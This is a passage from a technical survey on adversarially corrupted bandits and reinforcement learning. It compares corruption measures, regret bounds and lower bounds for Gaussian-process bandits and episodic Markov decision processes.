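4. averages the rewards at each point, computes the posterior mean from this epoch's data alone, and drops every point whose upper confidence bound is below the highest lower confidence bound.

By the definition of γ_T, the logarithm of the determinant never exceeds 2γ_T. The learner therefore recomputes at most 2γ_T/log η times per epoch and plays about as many different points, so the minimum number of plays per point can at most roughly double the length of an epoch. With l = 100,000, γ_T = 10 and log η = 1, the learner recomputes at most 20 times and plays each point at least 5,000 times. An adversary with a budget of 100 can then change any point's average by at most 0.02.

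Averaging does not change the posterior mean, although the paper calls its averaged estimator non-standard. The weight w_s(x) depends on a sample only through its location, so repeated samples of a point already have equal weights. The repeated plays provide the protection against corruption, and averaging gives the proof a corruption vector with a smaller norm. If an epoch has u rounds and at least n plays of every point, each entry of the averaged vector is at most C/n, and its Euclidean norm is at most C√u/n. Since n is of order l/γ_T, the confidence bounds widen by about Cγ_T/√l instead of C.

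By the end of the epoch, the greatest remaining standard deviation is about √(γ_T/l). Corruption can therefore hide a gap of about Cγ_T/√l · √(γ_T/l) = Cγ_T^{3/2}/l. Over the 2l planned rounds of the next epoch this adds up to order Cγ_T^{3/2}, whatever the value of l. For finite domains, and for continuous ones with Lipschitz reward functions, the regret is

√(γ_T T) + C·γ_T^{3/2},

up to logarithmic factors. With γ_T = 10 and C = 100, the corruption term is 3,160. It was 31,600 for the widened GP-UCB with T = 10,000, and that figure grows with √T.

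### Which bound is smaller for which kernel

Dividing Cγ_T^{3/2} by C√(γ_T T) gives γ_T/√T. The newer corruption term is therefore smaller only if γ_T < √T.

For the squared-exponential kernel in d dimensions, γ_T is of order (log T)^d, ignoring one further factor of log T. The newer term is then C(log T)^{3d/2}, which is far smaller than the other term, C√(T(log T)^d), when T is large enough. With all constants set to 1, the newer term is smaller when (log T)^d is less than √T. At T = 1,000,000, √T is 1,000, while (log T)^d is about 190 for d = 2 and about 2,600 for d = 3. In three dimensions, the newer term becomes smaller only somewhere between ten million and a hundred million rounds.

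Matérn kernels have a parameter ν for the smoothness of the functions they describe, and approach the squared-exponential kernel as ν grows. Their information gain is of order T^{d/(2ν+d)}, which is below √T exactly when ν > d/2. In the table, "widened" refers to the 2020 algorithm and "phased" to the 2022 one:

| d | ν | γ_T | Corruption term, widened | Corruption term, phased | Regret without corruption, widened |
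|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5/2 | T^0.29 | C·T^0.64 | C·T^0.43 | T^0.79 |
| 2 | 3/2 | T^0.40 | C·T^0.70 | C·T^0.60 | T^0.90 |
| 5 | 5/2 | T^0.50 | C·T^0.75 | C·T^0.75 | T |
| 4 | 3/2 | T^0.57 | C·T^0.79 | C·T^0.86 | T^1.07 |

The newer bound is better wherever the older one is below T. The older corruption term is smaller for rough functions in many dimensions, as in the last row, but the rest of the older bound exceeds T there. For d = 2, ν = 5/2 and T = 10⁶, ignoring constants, the older corruption term reaches T at C ≈ 140 and the newer one at C ≈ 2,700.

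In experiments, however, the widened GP-UCB usually had less regret than phased elimination. Bogunovic, Li and colleagues suggest that the 2020 analysis may be loose or that the newer algorithm has large constants.

### Lower bounds

Regret of order C is unavoidable in kernelized bandits too. For deterministic learners, Cai and Scarlett (2021), in *On Lower Bounds for Standard and Robust Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization*, proved stronger lower bounds of C(log T)^{d/2} for the squared-exponential kernel and C^{ν/(d+ν)} · T^{d/(d+ν)} for Matérn kernels. These bounds hold even without noise, for corruption budgets between a constant and slightly less than T.

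The proof uses a hidden peak, much as the proof of the order dC lower bound for linear bandits uses a hidden good arm. The true function is chosen at random from M functions, each with one narrow bump of height 2ε in a different place. The adversary pushes every observation down to 0, which uses almost none of its budget when the learner samples far from the peak. Over T samples, it therefore uses a total of about Tε/M on average over the M functions. If Tε is about CM, the budget lasts all T rounds for at least half of the functions. The learner then sees only zeros and typically incurs regret of about ε per round, for a total of order CM.

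The number of bumps that fit, M, depends on the kernel. It is of order (log(1/ε))^{d/2} for the squared-exponential kernel and (1/ε)^{d/ν} for Matérn kernels, which allow rougher functions. Solving Tε = CM for ε gives the two rates.

Cai and Scarlett state their result for C_∞. If the learner is deterministic, the adversary can limit its corruption to the next sampled point. If the budget is C and the adversary sees x_t, the same attack also works on a randomised learner, because the feedback is 0 whichever point the learner draws.

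These results rule out a regret of √(γ_T T) + C for such learners. They leave a gap between (log T)^{d/2} and (log T)^{3d/2} for the squared-exponential kernel. The gap is larger for Matérn kernels: with d = 2, ν = 5/2, C = 1,000 and T = 1,000,000, the lower bound is about 21,500 and the corruption term of phased elimination is about 373,000.

Part of this gap seems to come from the proof of the upper bound. The weight of the sample at x_s in the estimate at x is φ(x_s)ᵀM⁻¹φ(x), which is at most σ(x)σ(x_s)/λ. By the end of an epoch of length l, the standard deviations σ(x) and σ(x_s) are at most about √(γ_T/l), because the learner always samples where it is most uncertain. A total corruption of C therefore moves the estimate at any remaining point by at most about Cγ_T/l, and this adds regret of order Cγ_T in the next epoch. The argument does not need repeated plays. For a linear kernel it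 gives d·C, the optimal rate for linear bandits, whereas the published bound gives d^{3/2}·C. In the Matérn example, the corruption term would fall from 373,000 to about 52,000.

### When the kernel is wrong

A learner may also choose a kernel that does not fit the reward function. In *Misspecified Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization*, Bogunovic and Krause (2021) assume that some function with norm at most B is within ε of the true reward function everywhere. The true function may have a much larger norm or lie outside the kernel's function space.

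Many common kernels are universal, meaning that their functions can approximate any continuous function as closely as desired. With such a kernel, the learner can make ε arbitrarily small by choosing a large enough B, but a larger B also increases the B√(γ_T T) term in the regret.

As in linear bandits, the approximation error acts like a corruption of at most ε in every round. After t rounds the corruption vector has Euclidean norm at most ε√t, so the estimate at x moves by at most ε√(t/λ) · σ_t(x). Bogunovic and Krause widen the confidence bounds accordingly and obtain a misspecification term of εT√γ_T.

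To compare this with the corruption bounds, set C = εT:

| Algorithm | Term for an error of ε in every round | With ε = 0.01, T = 10,000, γ_T = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Widened by ε√t | εT√γ_T | 316 |
| Phased elimination with C = εT | εT·γ_T^{3/2} | 3,160 |
| Widened by C = εT | εT√(γ_T T) | 31,600 |

Replacing the Euclidean norm with the plain sum worsens the bound by the factor of √T that separates the first and last rows. For this reason, Bogunovic and Krause describe the 2020 bound as strictly suboptimal for misspecification. However, the algorithm with C = εT also protects against an adversary who concentrates the same total corruption in a few rounds.

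A learner can achieve the εT√γ_T term without knowing ε. In each epoch, Bogunovic and Krause's second algorithm repeatedly samples the most uncertain remaining point, then drops points using confidence bounds that assume ε is 0. It may wrongly drop the best point, but it always keeps one that is nearly as good. There are only about log T epochs, so the total loss from these mistakes stays within the εT√γ_T term. If the available points change randomly from round to round, the learner can instead run several algorithms with widened confidence bounds, each using a different guess for ε, and drop any whose rewards are lower than its regret bound allows. In general, no algorithm can avoid a misspecification term of order εT.

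### Corruption that ignores the action

A corruption of constant size in every round need not cause regret proportional to T, even if the constant is large. Kirschner and Krause (2021), in *Bias-Robust Bayesian Optimization via Dueling Bandits*, study feedback of the form

y_t = f(x_t) + b_t + noise,

where the adversary fixes b_t, with |b_t| ≤ C_max, before the learner draws x_t. It may use everything that happened earlier. The corruption function is constant over the domain, c_t(x) = b_t, so it raises or lowers all points equally and cannot change which one is best.

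Such shifts occur in free-electron lasers. The gas detectors that measure the laser's output need a new amplification setting as the signal grows, and this changes the scale of later readings. Shifts also arise when several learners each tune one part of a system without communicating and observe only the total reward. To each learner, the others' choices look like a changing b_t.

To remove the shift, the learner estimates differences between points. It picks two points, x¹ and x², tosses a fair coin and samples only one of them. If it sampled x¹ it records 2y_t, and if it sampled x² it records −2y_t. On average over the coin this is

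½ · 2(f(x¹) + b_t) − ½ · 2(f(x²) + b_t) = f(x¹) − f(x²).

For example, let the two rewards be 0.6 and 0.5, and let b_t be −3. Without noise, the learner records −4.8 or +5.0, which average to 0.1, the true difference. The shift becomes zero-mean noise, which averages out over many rounds.

The coin is essential because it stops the adversary from predicting x_t. Otherwise, the adversary could make b_t depend on the point, and the shift would no longer cancel.

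The learner can now use any algorithm for dueling bandits, a problem in which each observation compares two actions. Kirschner and Krause's own algorithm compares the point with the highest estimate to a challenger, which it chooses by weighing the likely regret against the information gained. The regret is of order

(C_max + σ) · γ_T√T,

up to logarithmic factors, where σ is the scale of the noise. With a linear kernel, ten features, C_max = 1 and a million rounds, C_max · d√T is 10,000. C_∞ can be as large as 1,000,000, so any guarantee that grows at least linearly with C_∞ would be empty.

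The maximum in C_∞ measures how large c_t is but not how much it varies over the domain. The difference between the highest and lowest values of c_t would be 0 here. But that difference alone could not serve as the budget for the one-sample method, because large shifts still add noise and the learner has to know C_max.

A second version samples both points in random order and subtracts one observation from the other. Its regret depends on the change in b between the two samples, so b itself may grow without limit. This version assumes that the adversary fixes both shifts before the learner chooses either point. In a simulation with a steady drift of −0.1 per round, it was the only tested method to avoid linear regret. When the shifts came from a simulated recalibration and stayed bounded, ordinary GP-UCB did about as well.

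### Outliers of any size

A crashed experiment or a failed sensor can return a number unrelated to the true reward. If one such outlier can be arbitrarily large, no finite budget C is valid. A learner that assumes C = 100 has no guarantee once a single sample is off by 101, and the posterior mean moves in proportion to the error, without limit. Raising the budget to cover the outlier does not help much. With T = 10,000 and γ_T = 10, the term C√(γ_T T) exceeds T once C is above about 32, and Cγ_T^{3/2} exceeds T once C is above about 316. Squared measures do not help either, since they are at least as large as C.

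Ezzerg, Bogunovic and Knoblauch therefore limit the number of corrupted samples, T_c, but not the size of each corruption. The adversary sees x_t before choosing the corruption. Counting corrupted samples has the opposite weakness, since a tiny error in every round gives T_c = T.

Their algorithm, RCGP-UCB, replaces the usual posterior with one that gives less weight to surprising observations. The learner compares each observation y with a centre g(x). If |y − g(x)| is at most a threshold L, the observation counts exactly as in ordinary GP-UCB. Beyond the threshold, the learner treats the observation as if its noise variance were larger by the factor

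1 + (|y − g(x)| − L)²/c²,

where c is a scale parameter, and also applies a correction to its value. With L = 2 and c = 1, an observation 12 away from the centre has 101 times the usual variance. The weighted regression of He and colleagues for linear bandits reduces the weight of unfamiliar actions before seeing the reward, whereas this method judges the reward itself.

If all clean observations fall within the threshold, the robust estimate differs from the one based on clean data alone by at most a constant times √T_c · σ_clean(x), where σ_clean is the posterior standard deviation without the corrupted samples. The square root appears because the Euclidean norm of T_c errors of bounded influence grows at most like √T_c. The learner does not know which samples are clean, so it has to replace σ_clean with the standard deviation it can compute, multiplied by a factor that grows like T_c.

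The first of the algorithm's two versions keeps the centre at 0 and sets L from known bounds on the function and the noise. For the squared-exponential kernel, its regret is sublinear if T_c grows more slowly than T^{1/4}. The second version also runs a copy of the first and uses that copy's estimate as its centre. An adversary can then try to move the centre away from the clean observations, and the guarantee holds only for T_c below T^{1/7}. For a million rounds, ignoring constants, these limits are about 32 and 7 outliers. If the learner could observe σ_clean, the limits would rise to T^{1/2} and T^{1/3}. Without outliers, both versions match GP-UCB's regret bound.

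The proofs assume that the learner knows T_c and a bound on the function. With the same knowledge, a simpler method seems to give a better guarantee. The learner clips observations, as Wei and colleagues do, to a range from −L to L that contains almost all clean ones. The total corruption is then at most 2L·T_c, so the learner can run an algorithm for known budgets with C = 2L·T_c. Under the squared-exponential kernel and up to logarithmic factors, the widened GP-UCB then has sublinear regret for T_c up to about √T, and robust phased elimination does for T_c up to about T. Unlimited errors make a sum of magnitudes useless for raw observations, but clipping makes it useful again if the learner can bound the clean ones.

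Clipping needs a well-chosen L, because too low a value cuts off the peak the learner is looking for. The version with a moving centre may be less sensitive to this choice. In experiments, Ezzerg and his co-authors set the assumed bound on the function to 1 even for functions with larger values and saw no loss in performance. They also estimated T_c by counting the observations beyond the threshold.

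They ran three experiments, each with ten random seeds and about T^{1/3} outliers:

- On a standard one-dimensional test function, the adversary reported low values near the peak and high values far from it, as early as it could. After 100 rounds GP-UCB had the most regret, and the version with a moving centre kept its regret low.
- The second task was to tune the learning rate and weight decay of an image classifier, with simulated crashes that returned a value of −2. Over 140 rounds, RCGP-UCB and an older heuristic that discards suspected outliers both coped well, while GP-UCB often avoided good settings after a crash.
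- In a simulated lunar landing with 36 parameters, no method had settled after 300 rounds. RCGP-UCB did better than GP-UCB, and the other robust methods did worse.

Ezzerg et al. take the results as a sign that the proven limits are too pessimistic. But runs this short can hardly test a growth rate, because at T = 100, T^{1/4} is about 3 and T^{1/3} is about 5.

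## Measuring corrupted rewards and transitions in Markov decision processes

The count of outliers in the last section has an older counterpart in reinforcement learning. When Lykouris and colleagues began the study of corrupted episodic MDPs in 2019, they measured corruption by the number of corrupted episodes,

N = Σ_t 1{the adversary corrupts episode t}.

In such an episode the adversary may replace the whole process, including the rewards, the transitions at every step and the distribution of the first state. *On Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Corruption and Its Application to Block MDP* (2021) uses the same count. The count does not depend on the size of a change, so N equals T if the environment is slightly altered in every episode, and a bound that grows linearly with N is then vacuous.

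### From counting episodes to comparing kernels

Finer measures compare the mean rewards r_t(s, a) and transition probabilities p_t(·|s, a) that the learner faces in episode t with the true r and p. To keep the formulas short, we assume that each state belongs to one step of the episode, and we write S_h for the set of states at step h. If the same page can come up at several steps, we treat it as a separate state at each step.

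In *Improved Corruption Robust Algorithms for Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Du and Jamieson measure rewards and transitions separately:

c_t^r = Σ_h max_{s∈S_h, a} |r_t(s, a) − r(s, a)|,

c_t^p = Σ_h max_{s∈S_h, a} ‖p_t(·|s, a) − p(·|s, a)‖₁.

The ℓ1 distance ‖·‖₁ adds up the absolute differences over all next states. It is twice the total variation distance (TV), so it lies between 0 and 2. Summing over episodes gives two budgets, C^r and C^p. (Wei and colleagues use the symbol C^r for something else, the squared measure C_sq,∞.)

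Wei and colleagues combine rewards and transitions in one number by means of the Bellman operator. Given a function V that assigns a value to each next state, the operator returns the immediate reward plus the expected next value:

(𝒯V)(s, a) = r(s, a) + Σ_s′ p(s′|s, a) V(s′).

Let 𝒯_t be the same operator with r_t and p_t. The corruption of episode t is

c_t = H · max_{s,a} max_V |(𝒯_tV − 𝒯V)(s, a)|,

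where V ranges over all functions with values between 0 and 1. Summing c_t over episodes gives the MDP version of C_∞.

Ye, Xiong and colleagues (2023), in *Corruption-Robust Algorithms with Uncertainty Weighting for Nonlinear Contextual Bandits*, use the same operator but look only at the state-action pairs (s_{t,h}, a_{t,h}) along the learner's path:

ζ = max_h Σ_t max_V |(𝒯_tV − 𝒯V)(s_{t,h}, a_{t,h})|.

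This is the MDP version of the chosen-action sum C. The formal definition requires the bound to hold for any sequence of state-action pairs, which would make ζ a worst-case measure again. A footnote relaxes this to the pairs the learner visited, provided that regret refers to the uncorrupted process. ζ bounds the corruption at each step of the episode separately, so the total over all H steps can reach Hζ.

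All these measures assume that one process is the true one. Jin, Rouyer and colleagues (2023), in *No-Regret Online Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Losses and Transitions*, instead pick the reference kernel p′ that makes the total smallest:

C^P = min_p′ Σ_t Σ_h max_{s∈S_h, a} ‖p_t(·|s, a) − p′(·|s, a)‖₁.

Suppose an adversary replaces p with another kernel q in 7,000 of 10,000 episodes, and the distance between them, summed over steps, is 0.2. The corruption is 1,400 measured from p and 600 measured from q. By the triangle inequality, no other reference gives less than 600, so C^P = 600. Jin and colleagues can choose the reference freely because they compute regret on the processes the learner encounters. Computing it on a true process instead changes the regret by at most order C^P + C^L, ignoring factors of H, where C^L is the corruption of the losses, which they use instead of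 rewards.

A learner who knows the average kernel exactly may still misjudge a policy when the kernels vary. Wang, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Minimax Optimal Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, explain that this happens because averaging the kernels differs from averaging the visits they produce. Suppose a visit goes to page u in odd episodes and page v in even ones, and that u leads to a sale only in odd episodes and v only in even ones. Every visit then ends in a sale. Under the average kernel, a visit reaches each page half the time and each page leads to a sale half the time, so only half of visits end in a sale. C^P is 2T here, because the two kernels differ completely at both steps and any reference kernel is far from at least one of them.

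The last measure compares probabilities by their ratio. Ye, He and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Against Adversarial Corruption*, assume that the learner knows the rewards, and measure the corruption of the transitions by

C_ratio = max_h Σ_t max_s′ |p_t(s′|s_{t,h}, a_{t,h}) / p(s′|s_{t,h}, a_{t,h}) − 1|,

where s′ ranges over the next states that have positive probability under p. They write this simply as C. Like ζ, it counts only visited pairs and limits each step separately.

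| Paper | What it measures | Pairs | Steps | Adversary commits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lykouris and colleagues | whether the episode is corrupted | – | – | after seeing the policy |
| Chen, Du and Jamieson | reward change and ℓ1 distance, separately | worst | sum | before or after the action, in two versions |
| Wei and colleagues | change in the Bellman operator | worst | H times the largest | before the episode |
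| Ye and colleagues (2023) | change in the Bellman operator | visited | separate budgets | after seeing state and action |
| Jin and colleagues | ℓ1 distance from the best reference | worst | sum | before the first episode |
| Ye and colleagues (2024) | ratio of probabilities | visited | separate budgets | after seeing state and action |

### What a changed transition can do to value

Total variation connects most of these definitions. Compare p_t and p at one state-action pair. Some next states gain probability and others lose it. Both distributions sum to 1, so the total gain equals the total loss, and each is half the ℓ1 distance, which is the TV. If V takes values between 0 and 1, the change raises the expected value most when V is 1 on every state that gains and 0 on every state that loses. The increase is then exactly the total gain:

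max_V Σ_s′ (p_t(s′|s, a) − p(s′|s, a)) V(s′) = TV.

Swapping the zeros and ones gives −TV. For any change in reward, we can therefore choose a V for which the transition moves the result in the same direction, so the two effects add up:

max_V |(𝒯_tV − 𝒯V)(s, a)| = |r_t(s, a) − r(s, a)| + TV.

The Bellman measures thus measure corrupted transitions in units of reward. If total reward is at most 1, redirecting 1% of readers counts the same as changing the reward by 0.01.

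TV can also be interpreted as a count. The two distributions overlap by 1 − TV, the sum over next states of the smaller of the two probabilities, so one can imitate p_t by drawing the next state from p and replacing it in a fraction TV of visits. Suppose TV is 0.001 at one visited pair in each of 10,000 episodes. An adversary who sees the next states before the learner does could produce the same data by replacing about 10 of them. N is 10,000 if it counts episodes in which the distribution changed, and about 10 if it counts episodes in which a next state was replaced.

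To see how errors build up over an episode, fix a policy and let V_h and V_{t,h} be its values from step h onward under the true and the corrupted process. If the policy plays a in state s,

V_{t,h}(s) − V_h(s) = r_t(s, a) − r(s, a) + Σ_s′ (p_t(s′|s, a) − p(s′|s, a)) V_{h+1}(s′) + Σ_s′ p_t(s′|s, a) (V_{t,h+1}(s′) − V_{h+1}(s′)).

The last sum contains the same difference one step later. Substituting the formula into itself until the end of the episode leaves one reward error and one transition error for each step, averaged over the paths the policy takes in the corrupted process. With rewards between 0 and 1 per step, V_{h+1} lies between 0 and H − h, so the transition error at step h is at most (H − h) · TV. The value of the episode therefore changes by at most

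Σ_h max_{s∈S_h, a} (|r_t(s, a) − r(s, a)| + (H − h) · TV).

A reward error affects value once, but a transition error can affect every later reward. With ten steps, a transition error of 0.01 in total variation distance can change the value by 0.09 at step 1, by 0.01 at step 9, and not at all at step 10. In the notation of Chen, Du and Jamieson, the bound is at most c_t^r + (H − 1)c_t^p/2.

The factor H in Wei and colleagues' definition comes from the same calculation. They scale rewards to at most 1/H per step, so all values lie between 0 and 1, and corruption at each step changes a policy's value by at most |r_t − r| + TV. Over H steps, every policy's value therefore changes by at most H times the largest such error, which is c_t, just as a reward in a bandit changes by at most the worst-action corruption of the round. Errors add up the same way in their analysis of linear MDPs, where rewards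 and transitions are linear in known features. The learner's optimistic value can fall short of the true optimum by 2c_t/H for each remaining step, and so by at most 2c_t over the episode.

Corrupted transitions also change how often the learner visits each state. Jin and colleagues show that, under any policy, the probability of visiting a given state changes by at most the episode's contribution to C^P. They need this result because they divide each observed loss by an upper bound on the probability of visiting the state where the loss occurred. That upper bound is computed from the transition kernels the learner considers plausible, so the true probability can exceed it when the kernel is corrupted.

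### Factors of H that come from the units

The measures treat the steps of an episode in three ways, and this alone can make them differ by a factor of H. Suppose H = 10 and the adversary changes a transition probability from 0.50 to 0.51 at a pair the learner visits, either at one step or at each of the first nine. (The tenth transition ends the episode.) There is no reward corruption, and most episodes are clean, so the true kernel is the best reference for C^P. A corrupted episode then adds the following amounts:

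| Measure | One step changed | Nine steps changed |
|---|---|---|
| Number of corrupted episodes | 1 | 1 |
| Chen, Du and Jamieson (C^p), Jin and colleagues (C^P) | 0.02 | 0.18 |
| Wei and colleagues | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Ye and colleagues (2023), at each changed step | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Ye and colleagues (2024), at each changed step | 0.02 | 0.02 |

Wei's number is five times C^p when one step changes and about half of C^p when nine do, so no fixed exchange rate exists between them. If m_h is the largest TV at step h, the general relation is

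max_h m_h ≤ Σ_h m_h ≤ H · max_h m_h.

The left-hand inequality is an equality when only one step is corrupted, and the right-hand inequality is an equality when all steps are corrupted equally. The sums in C^p and C^P are twice the middle expression because they use the ℓ1 distance.

These differences carry over to regret bounds. A bound of √T + C in Wei's units and one of √T + Hζ in the units of Ye and colleagues (2023) give the same guarantee when the worst pair is always the one visited, although the second looks worse by a factor of H. The corruption term in Ye and colleagues' bound has no separate H because they multiply ζ by a dimension that already sums over the H steps.

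Papers also scale rewards differently, which can cause confusion. Lykouris and colleagues and Jin and colleagues allow a reward or loss of up to 1 per step, and Chen, Du and Jamieson allow an episode's total to reach H. Wei and colleagues allow at most 1/H per step. Both papers by Ye and colleagues cap the total at 1, which still permits a single reward of 1 at the end of an episode. Dividing all rewards by H divides regret and reward corruption by H but leaves TV, C^p and C^P unchanged. A bound of H√T + H·C^P on the larger scale therefore becomes √T + C^P on the smaller one, even though the algorithm and data are the same.

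*Adapting to Stochastic and Adversarial Losses in Episodic MDPs* (2025) assumes that the loss of a whole episode is of order 1, while earlier work assumes this of each step. It therefore multiplies the earlier regret bounds by 1/L, where L is the number of steps per episode, before comparing them with its own. Papers also define T differently. Lykouris and colleagues use it for the total number of steps, while some papers use it for the number of episodes. With 10,000 episodes of ten steps each, √T is about 316 under the first definition and 100 under the second.

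Even when the scales match, a measure can overstate the effect of corruption. Suppose the adversary redirects every reader at one step, so that the TV at that step is 1. With H = 10, Wei's c_t is at least 10, although no policy's value can change by more than 1. The factor H allows for errors at every step, and it applies even when only one step has an error.

### Absolute and relative changes in probability

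TV measures how much probability moves, while the ratio measure compares the change with the probability that was there before. Consider a link that leads to one of two pages:

| Probability of the first page | TV | Ratio measure |
|---|---|---|
| from 0.01 to 0.02 | 0.01 | 1 |
| from 0.02 to 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.5 |
| from 0.50 to 0.51 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

In each row, 1% of readers end up on a different page. If one page is worth 1 and the other is worth 0, the link's value changes by 0.01 in every row, but the ratio measure is 50 times as large in the first row as in the last. Over 100 visits to the link, the TV adds up to 1 in both of these rows, while the ratio measure adds up to 100 in the first and 2 in the last.

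Two inequalities connect the measures. Let ρ be the largest value of |p_t(s′)/p(s′) − 1| at a given state-action pair. Then

TV = ½ Σ_s′ p(s′) |p_t(s′)/p(s′) − 1| ≤ ρ/2,

because a weighted average is at most the maximum. In the other direction, no single probability changes by more than the TV, so ρ ≤ TV/p_min, where p_min is the smallest positive probability under p. The change from 0.50 to 0.51 makes the first inequality an equality, and the change from 0.01 to 0.02 does the same for the second. The ratio measure is therefore never less than twice the TV, and with rare next states it can be larger by any factor.

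Ye and colleagues (2024) use ratios because their learner chooses the model under which the observed transitions are most likely, which means adding up logarithms of probabilities. A transition that is nearly impossible under a model changes this sum far more than an ordinary one. To limit the damage, they reduce the weight of observations about which the learner is uncertain, as He and colleagues do in linear bandits. This works only if the error from each corrupted observation is at most the corruption times the learner's uncertainty. Least squares gives such a product directly. The log-likelihood does not, but the product can be recovered when p_t/p is close to 1, because the difference between p_t and p is then a small multiple of p.

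The ratio measure also requires the corrupted and true transitions to have the **same support**, meaning the same next states have positive probability under both. The adversary can make an unlikely page more likely, but it cannot send a reader to a page the link never leads to.

Without this condition, the formula would count sending readers to an impossible page as far less corruption than sending them to a rare one. Suppose a link leads to page A with probability 0.999 and to page B with probability 0.001. If an adversary moves half of all readers to B, B's probability rises to about 0.5 and the measure is about 500. If the adversary instead sends half of all readers to a new page, which the link could not lead to before, the probabilities of A and B halve. The measure is then only 0.5, about a thousandth as large, because the maximum runs only over next states that are possible under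 p.

Under this condition, the adversary cannot change a transition if the action always leads to the same next state, as a move in a board game or a working link does. A process with only deterministic transitions therefore has C_ratio = 0 against every permitted adversary, whereas under TV or a count the adversary could redirect any move.

Other models let the adversary choose the next state freely. In *Robust Asynchronous Q-Learning under Reward and State Corruption via Batching* (2026), a corrupted observation may contain any next state and any reward, however large. *On Corruption-Robustness in Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which studies learning from a fixed dataset, lets the adversary corrupt a fraction ε of the samples and replace the true next state with any other. Both models are closer to counting corrupted samples than to measuring a ratio. Sending the learner to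 a state it could never have reached gives a total variation (TV) of 1, but no finite value of the ratio measure covers it.

### Changes that do not matter, and small ones that do

Corrupted transitions can be at a large total variation (TV) distance from the true ones and still do little harm. Suppose two product pages have the same content and lead to the same sales, and an adversary sends every reader bound for the first page to the second. The TV distance is 1 at each visit, but the true value of every policy stays the same.

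Such changes matter because the learner does not know V*, the value under the best policy, and works backwards from its own optimistic estimates. These are higher for the page it has visited less, so redirecting readers between the two product pages changes its estimate for the link, even though the pages' true values are equal. Measuring only the change in expected true value, |Σ_s′ (p_t(s′) − p(s′)) V*(s′)|, would give 0 and miss this effect. The learner's estimates also depend on past corruption, and the proofs cover every possible estimate by taking the maximum over all V.

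Research on misspecified models uses a "local" measure of error that is much smaller than the worst case, at least when the learner groups similar states together. Wei and colleagues leave open whether corruption has a similar, less pessimistic measure, and how a learner could be robust under it without knowing the budget.

Taking the maximum over all state-action pairs also counts changes the learner never encounters. Suppose every policy reaches an old help page in one episode out of 1,000, and the adversary rewires all the page's links in each of 10,000 episodes. The TV on the worst pair adds up to 10,000. With H = 10, C^p is 20,000 and Wei's total is at least 100,000. The learner sees the page only about ten times, so ζ is about 10. The possible harm is on the same scale as ζ. If an episode's total reward is at most 1, what happens after the help page can change a policy's value by at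 most 0.001 per episode, or 10 in all. However, like the chosen-action sum in bandits, ζ depends on where the learner goes.

In bandits, this gap between the worst and the visited case disappears for a deterministic learner, because the adversary can predict the action and corrupt only that one. In an MDP, the gap can remain, because an adversary who commits before the episode can predict a deterministic policy but not which states the random transitions will lead to. It therefore has to prepare a corruption for every state it wants to attack. The gap closes only if the adversary can wait at each step until it sees the state and action. Chen, Du and Jamieson consider such an adversary, which they call "cheated". It can leave all other pairs alone, so the maximum over pairs is the change at the visited one.

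A change with a small TV can do a lot of harm if it occurs in a gateway state, one that many paths pass through. Suppose each visit to a site has 100 steps, with a reward of at most 1 per step, and an action on the home page leads to a section where every later step earns 1. An adversary redirects 1% of the readers who take this action to a section that earns nothing. The TV is 0.01, but the action's apparent value falls by 0.99. The same change at step 99 would lower the apparent value by 0.01. C^p and C^P increase by 0.02 in both cases. If rewards are at most 1/H per step, the drops in value are 0.0099 and 0.0001, while Wei's c_t is 1 for both. Weighting the TV at each step by the number of steps that remain would distinguish the two cases, but none of the six measures does this.

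Gateways raise a different problem when the adversary permanently controls one. Schlisselberg, Lancewicki and Mansour (2026), in *Online Learning in MDPs with Partially Adversarial Transitions and Losses*, give the example of a single vulnerable router in a communication network. If the router misroutes traffic the same way every time, C^P is 0, because the best reference kernel includes the fault. If it keeps changing where it sends traffic, C^P can grow in proportion to T, even though the rest of the network works perfectly.

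Schlisselberg and colleagues therefore count the steps at which the transitions may be adversarial. This number, Λ, is 1 for the router, however badly it behaves, and H − 1 when the adversary controls every transition that matters. The set of adversarial steps is fixed across episodes, so an attacker who attacks in only ten episodes, but at a different step each time, has a small C^P but can have a Λ of 10.

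## What regret bounds charge for corruption in Markov decision processes

In tabular MDPs, where the learner can keep separate statistics for every state and action, the best regret in terms of T and C is of order √T + C, as in bandits. The first algorithm to reach this rate without knowing the corruption budget appeared in 2021, two years after the first results on corrupted MDPs. The rates below omit constants and logarithmic factors. S and A are the numbers of states and actions.

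### From C√T + C² to √T + C

Lykouris and colleagues proved a regret bound of C√T + C², where C is the number of corrupted episodes. They run copies of a learning algorithm at different sampling rates, so the rarely used copies receive few corrupted episodes. A copy that can withstand C corrupted episodes receives only about one in every C episodes, so it takes about C times as long to rule out a bad action.

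Chen, Du and Jamieson, in *Improved Corruption Robust Algorithms for Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the count with the magnitudes C^r for rewards and C^p for transitions. They also removed the product of C and √T. Against an adversary that commits before the learner picks its policy, their bound is

√T + (1 + C^p)(C^p + C^r).

If the adversary corrupts only rewards, C^p is 0 and the bound is √T + C^r, so the quadratic growth comes from corrupted transitions. With a million episodes and a total corruption of 1,000, the bound is 2,000 if all the corruption is in the rewards and about a million if it is all in the transitions.

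The method treats every policy as an arm and estimates all policies together. Estimating them to accuracy ε takes about 1/ε² episodes. If the transition corruption during those episodes exceeds about 1/ε, the estimation routine may fail to finish, and the learner then has to repeat the stage. The method is also impractical, since even ten states, two actions and five steps give 2⁵⁰ policies, or about 10¹⁵.

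Chen, Du and Jamieson prove a regret bound of √T + (C^p + C^r)² against an adversary that sees each action before choosing the corruption. A quadratic term is hard to avoid against such an adversary, because an episode with one step is a bandit round, and a bandit learner whose regret is about √T without corruption can have regret proportional to T when the adversary has a budget of about 2√T.

Wei and colleagues removed the square for the adversary that commits first. Their building block is a version of UCBVI that knows C. Corruption can shift the estimates for a state-action pair with n visits by about C/n, so the learner adds this amount to the pair's bonus. Over n visits these additions sum to C(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n), or about C log n. With SA pairs, the regret is of order

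√(SAT) + SA·C,

apart from factors of H and a term that does not grow with T. For SA = 10, C = 1,000 and a million episodes, the two parts are about 3,200 and 10,000.

Wu and colleagues proved in 2021 that regret of order √T + C is unavoidable when C is the number of corrupted episodes. Their lower bound carries over to corruption measured by magnitude. An episode adds at most 2H to the measure Wei and colleagues use, so a magnitude budget of C is enough to corrupt at least C/(2H) episodes completely.

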